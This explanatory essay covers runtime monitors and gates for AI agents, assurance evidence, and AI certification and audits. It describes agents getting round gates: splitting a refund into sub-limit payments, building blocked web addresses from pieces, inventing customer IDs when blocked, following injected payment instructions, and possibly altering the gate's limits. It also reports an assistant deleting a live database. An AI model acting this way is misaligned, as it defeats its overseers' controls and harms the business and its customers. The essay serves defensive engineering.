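A monitor has only the trace so far, so it needs three verdicts. The verdict is true if every continuation would satisfy the rule, false if none would, and inconclusive otherwise. The table shows which verdicts are possible while the agent is still running.

| Rule | Can become false | Can become true |
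|---|---|---|
| No large refund without approval | yes | no |
| The agent looks up the order at some point | no | yes |
| Every complaint gets a reply within 24 hours | yes | no |
| Every complaint eventually gets a reply | no | no |

A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would still produce a verdict of true or false. The last rule in the table is not monitorable, so a monitor for it would run forever without reaching a verdict. For boundary A, the verdict on a trace with no violations stays inconclusive until the run ends, so monitoring alone cannot support a claim that the system never violates it.

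### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from what the program has done so far, so if it halts one run after a certain beginning, it will halt every run with that beginning. It can therefore reject a run only if some finite beginning of that run already breaks the rule, whatever happens next.

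This result is an upper limit, because a monitor may be unable to enforce even a safety property. Halting the agent can't enforce the rule about replying within 24 hours, because time still passes. Halting also makes other rules too easy to keep, since an agent that never does anything will never break boundary A.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied edit automata, monitors that can also hold back a step or insert one. Such a monitor could hold a $620 refund, ask a manager and release it once the manager approves. It could also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment must eventually have an entry in the accounts. A payment without an entry is not yet a violation, so a monitor that can only halt the agent never has grounds to stop it. An edit automaton can hold each payment until the agent writes the entry, then release both. This works only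 if the agent can continue while the payment is held. If the agent waits for a receipt before writing the entry, the monitor will never release the payment.

### An automaton for boundary A

To check boundary A, the shop can keep a separate trace for each order and mark two kinds of event: *P*, a manager's approval of a large refund, and *R*, the payment of a refund above $500. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, the rule is:

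G (*R* → Y (¬*R* S *P*))

G means "at every step", → means "if the first, then the second", Y means "at the previous step", ¬ means "not" and S means "since". In words, whenever the agent pays a large refund, somebody has already approved one, and the agent has paid no large refund since that approval. Each approval therefore covers one refund, and an approval that arrives after the payment doesn't count.

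A program can check this formula with an automaton, a small machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. This one has three:

| Current state | After an approval | After a large refund | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violation | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Waiting | Approved |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The automaton starts in Waiting. Here it processes two short traces that contain the same events in a different order:

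| Step | First trace | State | Second trace | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent looks up order | Waiting | Agent looks up order | Waiting |
| 2 | Manager approves refund | Approved | Agent pays $620 | Violation |
| 3 | Agent pays $620 | Waiting | Manager approves refund | Violation |
| 4 | Agent tells customer | Waiting | Agent tells customer | Violation |

An enforcement gate looks up the next state before the payment service acts. In the second trace, it would refuse the refund at step 2 and stay in Waiting, because no money has moved. The approval at step 3 would change the state to Approved, and the agent could then retry the refund. The gate needs to store only one state per order, and each check takes the same time however long the trace becomes.

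In this automaton, two consecutive approvals cover only one refund. A shop that wants them to cover two has to count unused approvals, and a machine with a fixed number of states can count only up to a fixed maximum. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a similar restriction in ordinary temporal logic, which can require an alarm within a given number of steps but has no arithmetic. Capping the rate of false alarms over a moving period therefore requires a richer language or a special encoding.

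### How much of B and C a program can check

Boundary B (no personal data sent to anyone not entitled to it) has an even shorter formula: at every step, if the agent sends personal data to someone, that person is entitled to it. But a program often cannot recognise paraphrased personal data or tell who is entitled to it.

Schneider also pointed out that a leak may not be a property of any single trace. Suppose the agent writes "I can't discuss delivery" only to people asking about customers who live abroad. The message contains no personal data, but it reveals that the customer lives abroad. A monitor that observes only that run can't detect the leak, because it can't compare the message with what the agent would have written if the customer didn't live abroad.

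The usual remedy is a stricter rule that a program can check. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a gate that checks each tool call against rules about the sequence of events. One rule lets a retail agent open an order only if the agent has already successfully looked up a customer by email address and that customer owns the order. The researchers also tested DynaGuard, a safeguard in which a language model judges whether the agent is following the policy. Under DynaGuard, the agent opened an order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer. Agent-C blocks the agent from opening the order in that situation. But its rule identifies the customer only by email address, so a former husband who knows the address would pass the check. The shop would then have broken boundary B even though the gate had enforced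 its rule perfectly.

A program can check very little of Boundary C (no misleading statement to a customer). A gate could compare any return period the agent quotes with the one in the shop's policy. It could also use a language model to judge whether each message is misleading, but the model would make errors, so the gate could no longer guarantee the result.

### The argument for "never"

For boundary A, the shop can construct an argument that really does lead to a never claim:

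1. Every refund passes through the gate.
2. The gate implements the rule.
3. The information that the gate uses is true.
4. Nobody, including the agent, can alter the gate or switch it off.
5. Therefore no refund above $500 leaves the shop without a recorded approval.

Unlike the argument from clean tests, this argument guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true. The conclusion also holds whatever the model's probabilities are, so changing the model does not weaken it.

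The only remaining uncertainty is whether the premises hold. The shop can check them by inspecting software and permissions, which is usually much quicker than waiting for rare events. Research on gates for language-model agents gives some idea of how each premise fails.

### Actions that bypass the gate

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules that a gate can apply. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's verified family and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. Other rules may stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or ask the language model to reconsider. The gate runs inside the loop that plans and executes the agent's actions, and each check takes milliseconds.

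The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. With AgentSpec, a household robot carried out no dangerous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories. Without it, the robot carried out as many as 79 percent in one category, tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The robot completed slightly fewer safe tasks with AgentSpec, 54.3 percent instead of 58.6 percent. A driving agent using AgentSpec obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios. For an agent that writes and runs code, AgentSpec stopped more than 90 percent of unsafe executions.

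Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests. The results therefore show that rules can stop dangers somebody has already described, but they are weaker evidence about unforeseen ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 percent of the risky code and 71 percent of the household hazards, and kept the driving agent within the law in five of the eight scenarios.

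The agent that writes code has a tool for running Python, which can do anything that Python can do on that computer, so the gate has to determine what a program will do before it runs. One rule searches the program's text for web addresses outside an approved list. A program could bypass this rule by assembling a forbidden address from harmless-looking pieces. Wang and colleagues consider the rule enough for a first safeguard, but note that tracking how data moves through the program could make detection more accurate.

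If the refund agent could run code on a computer that holds the payment service's password, a gate on its refund tool would be very weak evidence that refunds stay within bounds, because the agent could pay them without using the tool. The gate belongs inside the payment service, where every payment has to pass through it. The shop can check this by listing every account and program with permission to pay refunds, then comparing the bank's list of outgoing payments with the gate's log.

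### Rules that differ from the policy

Boundary A is short enough for an engineer to translate into code and check by hand. Most company policies run to many pages, so engineers may want a language model to translate them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified this translation as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatical 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. A monitor with the wrong formula can report no violation during a run that breaks the intended rule.

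Those figures come from planning problems and an old model, so they may be too pessimistic for company policies. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's rules for a retail policy, and a small agent did exactly as well with those rules as with ones written by hand.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured more directly how often a language model makes mistakes when it turns a policy into rules. The system gives a policy document to a language model five times and asks for rules each time. A conventional program then repairs or rejects rules that could not work and keeps those that appear in most of the five versions. For example, a retail policy told the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could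 have got past that point. The program repaired or rejected 13 percent of the proposed rules for a retail agent and 37 percent for an airline agent because of faults like this.

The researchers tested the finished gate on τ²-bench, a newer version of the τ-bench customer-service tasks. They counted violations with a separate set of rules that they had written by hand, because a gate measured by its own rules would look perfect. In 456 retail simulations without the gate, the agent broke the policy in 188 of the 611 actions that changed data. In 456 simulations with the gate, it did so in 40 of 582. The 40 had these causes:

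| Cause | Violations |
|---|---|
| The gate had no rule about where a refund may go or against exchanging an item for itself | 21 |
| The rule requiring the customer's confirmation did not cover changes to the customer's stored address | 13 |
| The gate had no rule requiring the agent to look up the order first | 5 |
| The gate let through an action that its own rules forbid | 1 |

In 39 of the 40 cases, the violation occurred because the gate's rules were weaker than the policy. In the other case, an action got through that the rules should have blocked, and anyone who claims that violations never happen must explain how.

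The count of violations also depended on how well the researchers had translated the policy into rules for their own checker. They first measured a violation rate of 3.3 percent with the gate. They then had a language model review a sample of actions, checked the violations it flagged against the records, and found that their checker had missed violations of two clauses. After they added rules for these, the measured rate for the same actions was 6.9 percent. The gate's measured effect also depends on what counts as confirmation. The gate reduces the rate from 13.6 to 5.3 percent if one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent if each change needs its own "yes".

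### False information and altered gates

A correct rule can still give the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate whose policy is a short Python program, written by a language model together with conditions that the program must satisfy. Another program tries to prove that the policy program always satisfies those conditions, and the language model revises it until the proof succeeds or a limit on attempts is reached. But when the agent is running, a language model reads the agent's messages and fills in the values that the policy program needs, and the proof doesn't cover this step. For example, a program that correctly refuses a $620 refund will approve it if the model reads the amount as $62.

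In tests with four kinds of attack, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9 percent to zero. The proof may have contributed little to this result. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the success rate reached zero before they added the proof. A simpler safeguard, which asked a language model whether each action broke the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 40 percent of its tasks with that safeguard and 63 percent with VeriGuard. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a user has to check the conditions, since a language model wrote those as well.

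Some of Agent-C's rules require the customer's approval, which the agent records in the trace by calling *action_confirmed*, a tool the researchers added. The gate can therefore confirm that the agent recorded an approval, but not that the customer gave one. The gate in NOMOS accepts facts only from the customer's messages and from tool results, so it does not accept the sentence "the account holder has approved this" when an attacker hides it in a document. For boundary A, the approval should come from a manager's account that the agent cannot use.

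Made-up identifiers cause a similar problem. An agent that cannot find a customer's number may invent one, and a gate that only checks whether the agent supplied a number will let it continue. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems and found that only Agent-C addressed this problem, and only partly.

True information can also go out of date between the check and the action. The proof that Agent-C works assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime. Suppose two copies of the refund agent check the same unused approval at the same time. Each gate finds a valid approval, and the shop pays twice. The payment service can prevent this by checking the approval, marking it as used and paying the refund in one operation that nothing can interrupt.

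The last assumption is that nobody can alter the gate. An agent with access to the shop's settings could raise the limit from $500 to $5,000, perhaps while trying to fix an error message that the gate produced. The shop should therefore run the gate on a system the agent cannot access, and require a second person to approve any change to it. Attackers may also target the gate directly. Dantas and colleagues found that researchers had not systematically tested how well the whole chain, from written policy to blocked action, withstands attack.

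### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Even if all the premises are true, the gate enforces only the rule as written. Suppose a customer demands $1,497 back on one order and no manager is available, so the agent issues three refunds of $499. The gate correctly permits each one because it is below the limit, but the shop wanted a manager to review refunds that add up to this much.

The shop can change the rule to cover the total for each order, but the gate then has to add up amounts as well as remember a state. The agent could still spread the money over several orders or issue gift vouchers. Each correction closes only a route that somebody has thought of. A cruder rule that caps the combined daily total of refunds and vouchers, unless a manager approves more, may give more protection. That rule doesn't express what the shop wants either, but it limits the loss from any route that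 uses refunds or vouchers, including ones nobody foresaw.

Yu and colleagues observed a gap of this kind in a test with a banking agent. Attackers hid instructions in documents, telling the agent, for example, to send money to their account. The gate's policy allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. In 288 attack tests, the gate blocked every payment to the attackers. But in eight of them, the agent made a payment that the attackers had asked for, which the gate allowed because the recipient was somebody the user had paid before.

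Testing rules about sequences of actions is hard. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether the recorded attacks in existing benchmarks contain enough information for such tests. It evaluates monitors by replaying those recordings, so every monitor is tested on the same behaviour and the results don't vary by chance. But replay can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked, and a live agent might look for another way to do what was blocked.

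### Whether the agent can still do its work

Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which live agents looked for ways around a runtime gate. On τ-bench, the gate blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the gate stopped them from skipping an identity check, they invented customer identifiers, and when it rejected those, they invented more. The study's term for this drawback is the "verifier tax."

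The study used only two open models, and nobody has repeated it. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its main finding as "very low", as they do for seven of the nine principal claims they examined. Agent-C and NOMOS had much less effect on the work:

| Test | Measure | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks completed within the rules | 76.5 percent | 80.5 percent |
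| Agent-C, retail, GPT-5 | Tasks completed within the rules | 71.0 percent | 73.6 percent |
| NOMOS, retail | Tasks completed | 52.4 percent | 50.2 percent |
| NOMOS, retail | Tasks completed without a violation | 41.0 percent | 47.8 percent |
| NOMOS, airline | Tasks completed | 39.2 percent | 47.6 percent |

The small fall in completed retail tasks under NOMOS could easily be due to chance. The rise in retail tasks completed without a violation nearly disappears if one confirmation can cover several changes. On the airline tasks, the agent made a third as many changes with the gate as without it, yet completed more tasks. Two-thirds of the changes it made without the gate broke the policy, and many of those also caused the task to fail.

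These gates may do better because they help the agent find a permitted next step. When a proposed tool call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. NOMOS returns an error that names the violated clause, so the agent can change its plan. In VeriGuard, Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to violations. Ending the whole task at the first violation stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Only warning the agent let 11.9 percent of attacks succeed. Blocking the tool call and explaining the problem stopped every attack, and the agent completed 63 percent of its tasks.

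Agent-C kept its agents within the rules in 100 percent of tests. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93 percent of ordinary retail tasks, but in only 24 percent of retail tasks where the customer wanted something forbidden. Kamath and colleagues proved that every call Agent-C lets through leaves a trace that can still satisfy the rules, so a correct implementation, unlike an ordinary agent, has to score 100 percent on the rules as the researchers encoded them. The tests therefore mainly check the implementation. With the open model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time for ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

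Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. An agent can obey every rule for twenty steps and then be unable to finish the task without breaking one. The monitor will block that step, but by then a customer may have returned the goods expecting a refund that the agent isn't allowed to pay.

### Predicting violations

Some monitors try to warn earlier by estimating the chance of a violation later in the run. One of these, ProbGuard, learns a Markov chain from past traces. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

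Suppose the shop's traces suggest that an ordinary conversation ends without trouble 90 percent of the time and turns into a dispute 10 percent of the time. A dispute ends peacefully 70 percent of the time, becomes an ordinary conversation again 28 percent of the time, and leads the agent to attempt a forbidden refund 2 percent of the time. Let *d* be the chance of an eventual attempt from a dispute and *c* the chance from an ordinary conversation. Then:

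- *c* = 0.1 × *d*
- *d* = 0.02 + 0.28 × *c*

Solving these gives about 2.1 percent for *d* and 0.2 percent for *c*. If the shop sets a 1 percent threshold, the monitor will alert a person whenever a conversation turns into a dispute, before the agent has attempted anything.

According to Dantas and colleagues, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation in driving tests without raising a false alarm. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent while the agents still completed about 80 percent as many tasks as before. About a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, so ProbGuard can lower the rate of unsafe behaviour but cannot support a claim that it never occurs.

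ProbGuard also includes an analysis of how many traces it needs to learn probabilities close to the true ones at a given confidence. This guarantee depends on past traces resembling future use, the agent staying the same, and the states recording everything that affects what happens next. Tian and colleagues found that small models broke a rule more often after correctly carrying out a similar request. A chain whose states leave out earlier refunds would miss this effect. A chain that copies the observed frequencies can also underestimate rare events. If none of 150 recorded disputes led to an attempt, it will put the probability of an attempt at zero, though by the rule of three the probability could be as high as 2 percent.

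Koohestani's proposed system, AgentGuard, keeps learning while the agent works and models the agent's choices separately from their uncertain results. It can estimate, for example, the chance that a program-repair agent will ever fix a fault, so that an operator can stop a hopeless attempt. Koohestani demonstrates the system but reports no measured results, and developers still have to define the states by hand.

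We can also combine limits on probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The assume-guarantee approach, which Bensalem and colleagues apply to agents, gives each component a guarantee that holds only under certain assumptions about the rest of the system. Suppose the approval record is wrong for at most 1 in 1,000 large refunds and, among refunds with a correct record, the gate lets a forbidden one through at most 1 time in 10,000. Adding the two gives a limit of 11 forbidden payments in 10,000 large refunds, or about two a month for the refund agent. The sum is valid even if the same fault causes both kinds of error, but each figure needs its own evidence. For the gate, that could be a proof about its code or about 30,000 trials without an error. For the approval records, somebody has to ask managers whether they gave the approvals recorded in their names.

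## Evidence that would look the same if the system were out of bounds

Suppose the shop asks its managers whether they approved the refunds recorded in their names, and every manager says yes to every refund. The answers may be accurate, but managers who don't remember and see no reason to say no would give the same answers even if the approval records were wrong. A check is theater if its result would be about the same whether or not the system stayed within bounds. Theater can happen without dishonesty, and it is hard to recognise because it produces the same signatures and reports as real checking.

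### How much a pass is worth

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the system is within bounds divided by its probability if the system is out of bounds. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is within bounds by this ratio gives the odds after the check. Suppose a system within bounds passes a check 99 percent of the time and a system out of bounds passes 90 percent of the time. The ratio for a pass is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If the odds were even before the check, a pass raises them to 1.1 to 1, which moves the probability that the system is within bounds from 50 to 52 percent.

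A failure on the same check is much stronger evidence than a pass. A sound agent fails 1 percent of the time and an unsound one 10 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1 and the probability that the agent is sound falls from 50 to 9 percent. The check may therefore be worth running, even though a pass, the usual result, is very weak evidence that the agent is sound.

A repeated check usually misses the same violations each time. If an unsound agent passes once because the checker can't recognise its violations, it will pass all 31 times. Starting from even odds, the probability that the agent is sound should therefore stay near 52 percent, its value after the first pass. If the passes were independent, it would rise to 95 percent.

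Whether a check provides meaningful evidence also depends on the claim. The table applies the ratio to 3,000 independent test conversations without a violation. Each row starts with even odds between an agent that never violates a boundary and one that violates it at the stated rate.

| Violation rate of the unsound agent | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent is sound |
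|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0.25 percent | 400 | 99.8 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 percent | 20 | 95 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74 percent | 1.35 | 57 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97 percent | 1.03 | 51 percent |

The same test is strong evidence against a violation rate of 1 in 500 but practically none against a rate of 1 in 100,000, which for the refund agent would still mean two violations a month. The testers have done nothing wrong, but anyone who cites their result to rule out the lower rate is offering only the appearance of evidence.

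### Severity, security theater and ritual

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reaches a similar requirement without using prior odds. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data support a claim only if they fit it and the test would probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. In the first example, an unsound agent had only a 10 percent chance of doing worse, so the test was not severe in her sense.

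Mayo does not accept the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence, partly because it can ignore how the tester obtained the data. This objection matters for results that vendors publish. Suppose an unsound agent passes a benchmark 10 percent of the time and a sound one 99 percent. A single pass raises the probability that an agent is sound from 50 to 91 percent. But if the vendor ran the benchmark 20 times and published the best run, an unsound agent had an 88 percent chance of passing at least once, and the published pass raises the probability only to 53 percent. The ratio still gives the right answer if the calculation includes the 19 unpublished runs. A buyer who sees only one result can't do that calculation, so the buyer has reason to ask how many runs there were.

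The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the phrase "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. One of his examples was the soldiers who guarded American airports with unloaded guns after September 11, 2001. Schneier was concerned with whether a measure protects anyone, which is different from whether it is evidence. For example, a rule in an agent's prompt may prevent many violations, but its presence doesn't show how many remain.

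In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power explained how conscientious people can end up producing audits that are only for show. Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors couldn't easily judge medical care or teaching, so they examined each organisation's own systems for controlling quality. Organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted, and everyone could take comfort from a completed audit although nobody had looked closely at the work. An audit like this mainly tests record-keeping, which a bad hospital may do as well as a good one.

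### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most probably during the refuelling, and reached a very hot air pipe inside the aircraft. The design flaw had been there for many years.

The Nimrod already had a safety case (an assurance case about safety), which was meant to find hazards like this one. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft had drawn it up between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

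Haddon-Cave found that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented the work as finished without making clear to its customer that it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". The ministry's team then rated the remaining hazards on inadequate information. QinetiQ, which was supposed to check the work independently, supported the sign-off without examining the work properly.

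People who already believed the aircraft was safe would have written much the same document about a Nimrod without the dangerous pipe, so the document's existence was almost no evidence about the pipe. But the count of open hazards was a real warning, and anyone who asked how much of the analysis was complete would have found it. The 30 years of flying were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the Nimrod entered service in 1969 without air-to-air refuelling equipment, which the Royal Air Force added in 1982.

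Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter safety cases, written as far as possible by the people who run the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases".

### What vendors show to buyers of AI agents

A written policy would look the same at a company whose agent ignored it. It can be evidence that the company has decided what to forbid. To learn about the agent, a buyer could pick a few clauses and ask to see the code that enforces each one and a recent case in which that code blocked an action.

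Putting the rule in the agent's prompt is better, since the agent at least receives it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, models broke a rule much less often when it was in the user's instruction than when it was in an internal document. But Replit's coding assistant also had instructions and still deleted a live database. The text of a prompt is evidence only that the company gave the agent the rule. To measure the instruction's effect, the shop would have to run the same tests with and without it, including some in which the customer pleads, threatens or pretends to be a manager.

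Public benchmarks are useful for comparing models on the benchmarks' own tasks, and a bad score is a good reason to worry. A good score is less informative because developers may train on the public tasks, sometimes unintentionally, and because passing a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a system would withstand attackers who adapt. An unsound agent would be less likely to pass new tasks based on the shop's own conversations, if the developer had never seen those tasks.

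A dashboard that shows zero violations is evidence that the vendor's monitor flagged none, but it would also show zero if the monitor were switched off. The shop can test whether the monitor is on by planting a few violations and seeing whether the count changes.

Human approval may be a strong safeguard when there are only a few decisions a day. The shop's 2,000 large refunds a month come to about 95 each working day. Suppose the manager who handles them approves 99 percent of the proper refunds and 90 percent of the improper ones. She is then only 1.1 times as likely to approve a proper refund as an improper one, the same ratio as for the check in the first example. The agent still stays perfectly within boundary A, which requires only a recorded approval. The records would be excellent evidence that she approved every large refund, but almost no evidence that the refunds were proper. The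 shop could test how carefully she checks by mixing a few improper refunds into her queue each month and counting how many she rejects. If she misses most of them, the shop needs a shorter queue or more managers.

A one-time certificate supports a claim about one version of a system on the date of the tests. It is more useful if it lists the version and the number of tests and failures, and expires when the vendor changes certain parts. A system can still have a certificate while out of bounds, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when they exceeded emissions limits on the road.

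### The AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. It explained the scheme in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. A certificate covers an identified agent system. The standard has 51 requirements, on subjects from data privacy to preventing cyberattacks. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, these break down into 130 controls, half of them mandatory. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and contributes to the standard.

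The certificate is valid for 12 months, and outside testers must test the agent at least every three months for problems such as invented facts, harmful statements and unauthorised tool calls. In practice AIUC runs these tests. AIUC-accredited auditors examine the applicant's controls, and AIUC reviews their work and issues the certificate. The applicant pays for the process. It also chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

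The technical tests do provide evidence. Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category, which is seven times the largest control sample in the survey of audit firms. An agent that gives in to 1 percent of the attacks in a category would pass 417 independent tests only 1.5 percent of the time, so a clean result in that category would have a likelihood ratio of about 66. AIUC models the attacks on real incidents, so they are more demanding than ordinary conversations but don't include attacks that nobody has used yet. The ratio also assumes that the agent passed every test. A badge on a website doesn't show how many tests the agent failed, so a buyer should ask for the report that applicants receive, which has a full breakdown of the results.

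AIUC uses an unauthorised refund to show how the evidence fits together. The company would produce the configuration that restricts the agent's tools, the limits on transactions and the records of tool calls. Testers would then try to make the agent take forbidden actions. This combination is sensible for boundary A, because inspecting the configuration can support a claim about the gate, while the tests provide evidence of how the agent behaves. Human approval before sensitive actions is optional.

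Other requirements call for much less. Under two of them, on cyber misuse and on catastrophic misuse such as help with chemical or biological weapons, the company must "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society sections, where documents alone can satisfy some controls.

The quarterly tests are clearly better than a one-time certificate, but an agent can change many times in three months. If the shop replaced the refund agent's language model the day after a test, the new model could hold about 600,000 conversations before the next test. In its response to the consultation, AIUC recommends that banks repeat the affected checks after changes such as a new model, prompt, tool or permission, and the same advice would suit holders of its own certificate.

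AIUC also acknowledges that certification does not guarantee safety, and that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has set up the model or agent properly. The second point matters for ElevenLabs' customers, who can start with up to 75 percent of the requirements already met. An Italian property website certified its agent in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests. Customers may share much of the underlying platform, but their instructions and connected databases usually differ.

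### Who checks the checker

According to Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, AIUC first looks for gaps in the applicant's safeguards, then helps to close them, and only then runs the technical tests. An auditor then reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited.

Helping applicants may well make their agents safer, but a buyer also needs to know how many applicants ever fail. If 95 percent of agents that remain unsound would still be certified eventually, the certificate's likelihood ratio is at most about 1.05, however demanding each test looks. AIUC could provide much of this information by publishing how many applicants it has turned away and how many certified agents later failed a quarterly test.

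AIUC wrote the standard and also sells insurance that the certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers were the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would lose money on insured agents that cause harm. This argument is reasonable to the extent that AIUC, rather than other insurers, bears those losses. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's first investors, who put in $15 million, included a cofounder of Anthropic, whose models run many of the agents that might apply for certification.

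AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". Its own role illustrates this risk because it runs the technical tests for the whole scheme, so an attack missing from its collection will be missing from every certified agent's tests.

In October 2026 AIUC formed a partnership with the AICPA, the American accountants' body, to combine AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as data security. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. SOC 2 brings in a profession with long-standing rules on independence, but it doesn't test how an agent behaves, so evidence about behavior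 still comes from AIUC. The SOC 2 criteria are also about to change, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives January 15, 2027 as the last day for comments on a revision.

In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai, whose company sells these assessments, calls the partnership a promising step. She also writes that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the evaluator helped design the controls it is reviewing. AIUC's role in closing an applicant's gaps, as her colleague describes it, seems to deserve that scrutiny.

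### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six AI developers have promised to bring in outside auditors. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They signed in September 2026 without any deadlines, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates they agreed in December:

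| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance |

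No date has been set for the auditors to finish, and they will start a month before the companies need to have any standards. The standards are internal, so a company could adopt ones it already meets, and a favourable audit would then be likely whatever the state of its controls. It could equally set itself hard standards, and outsiders can only tell the difference if they can read them.

Desai notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring business to Schellman, but the gap is real. Among existing standards, SOC 2 covers a service company's controls, ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, and AIUC-1 covers particular agents in use. None was designed to establish whether safety controls work at a company developing the most advanced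 models.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such audits comparable by using four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Auditors examine a system for a limited time at the lowest level and check it continuously at the highest, where their methods are meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. Miles Brundage leads a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, so he also has an interest in the idea's success.

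The levels address the easily overlooked problem that a developer may choose which documents its auditor sees. A developer with something to hide will choose documents that don't reveal it, so the auditor may approve good and bad companies alike. Approval is better evidence when auditors can choose the records themselves, question staff and return unannounced, because they are then more likely to notice a problem. Readers who saw a label such as "level 1" would at least know that the auditors had not tried to rule out deception. They still wouldn't know whether the auditors were competent, which is a difficulty even in financial audit.

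AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers choosing their auditors, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer risks its own money if it judges a developer too generously. This incentive should work well for frequent, moderate losses such as mistaken refunds, because the insurer soon learns whether its judgement was right. The incentive is much weaker for a disaster that might happen once in 50 years and cost more than the insurer owns. The insurer could collect premiums for decades before anyone discovered that it had been too lenient.

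### What weak checks can still do

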